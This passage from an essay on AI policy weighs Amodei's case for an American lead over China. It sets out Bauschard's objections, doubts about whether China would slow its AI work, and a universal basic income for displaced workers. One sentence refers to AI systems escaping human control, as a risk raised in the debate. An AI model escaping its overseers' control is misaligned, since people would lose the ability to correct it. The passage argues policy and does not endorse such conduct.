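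Bauschard agrees with Amodei that America cannot simply stop while China continues. His main objection is that Amodei warns of AI systems escaping human control but assumes, when discussing China, that governments will still control them. Bauschard also fears that a very large American lead could provoke the conflict it was meant to prevent, since Beijing might act against Taiwan before the lead became permanent. Amodei could answer that a Chinese lead would also be dangerous, but that only shows each country has reason to fear the other's success.

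Much depends on whether China would slow down too. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears, that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and China won't. He complains that people in the industry rely on this argument while admitting they are not experts on China. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, the technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin calls the claim that China would race ahead "complete BS". Graylin may be too confident, since a government could promise to slow down and continue in secret. But Trump and Xi Jinping were discussing AI in autumn 2026, so Washington could at least ask for limits that each side could check.

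Even if Amodei's plan worked, it would do little for workers by itself. A delay of a few months might let a lab find a dangerous flaw in a model, but people who lose their jobs often need longer than that to retrain. Amodei has separately proposed a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, funded by taxes on AI companies, according to Semafor's *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (2026). It would reach workers directly, and Congress could introduce it whatever the size of the American lead.
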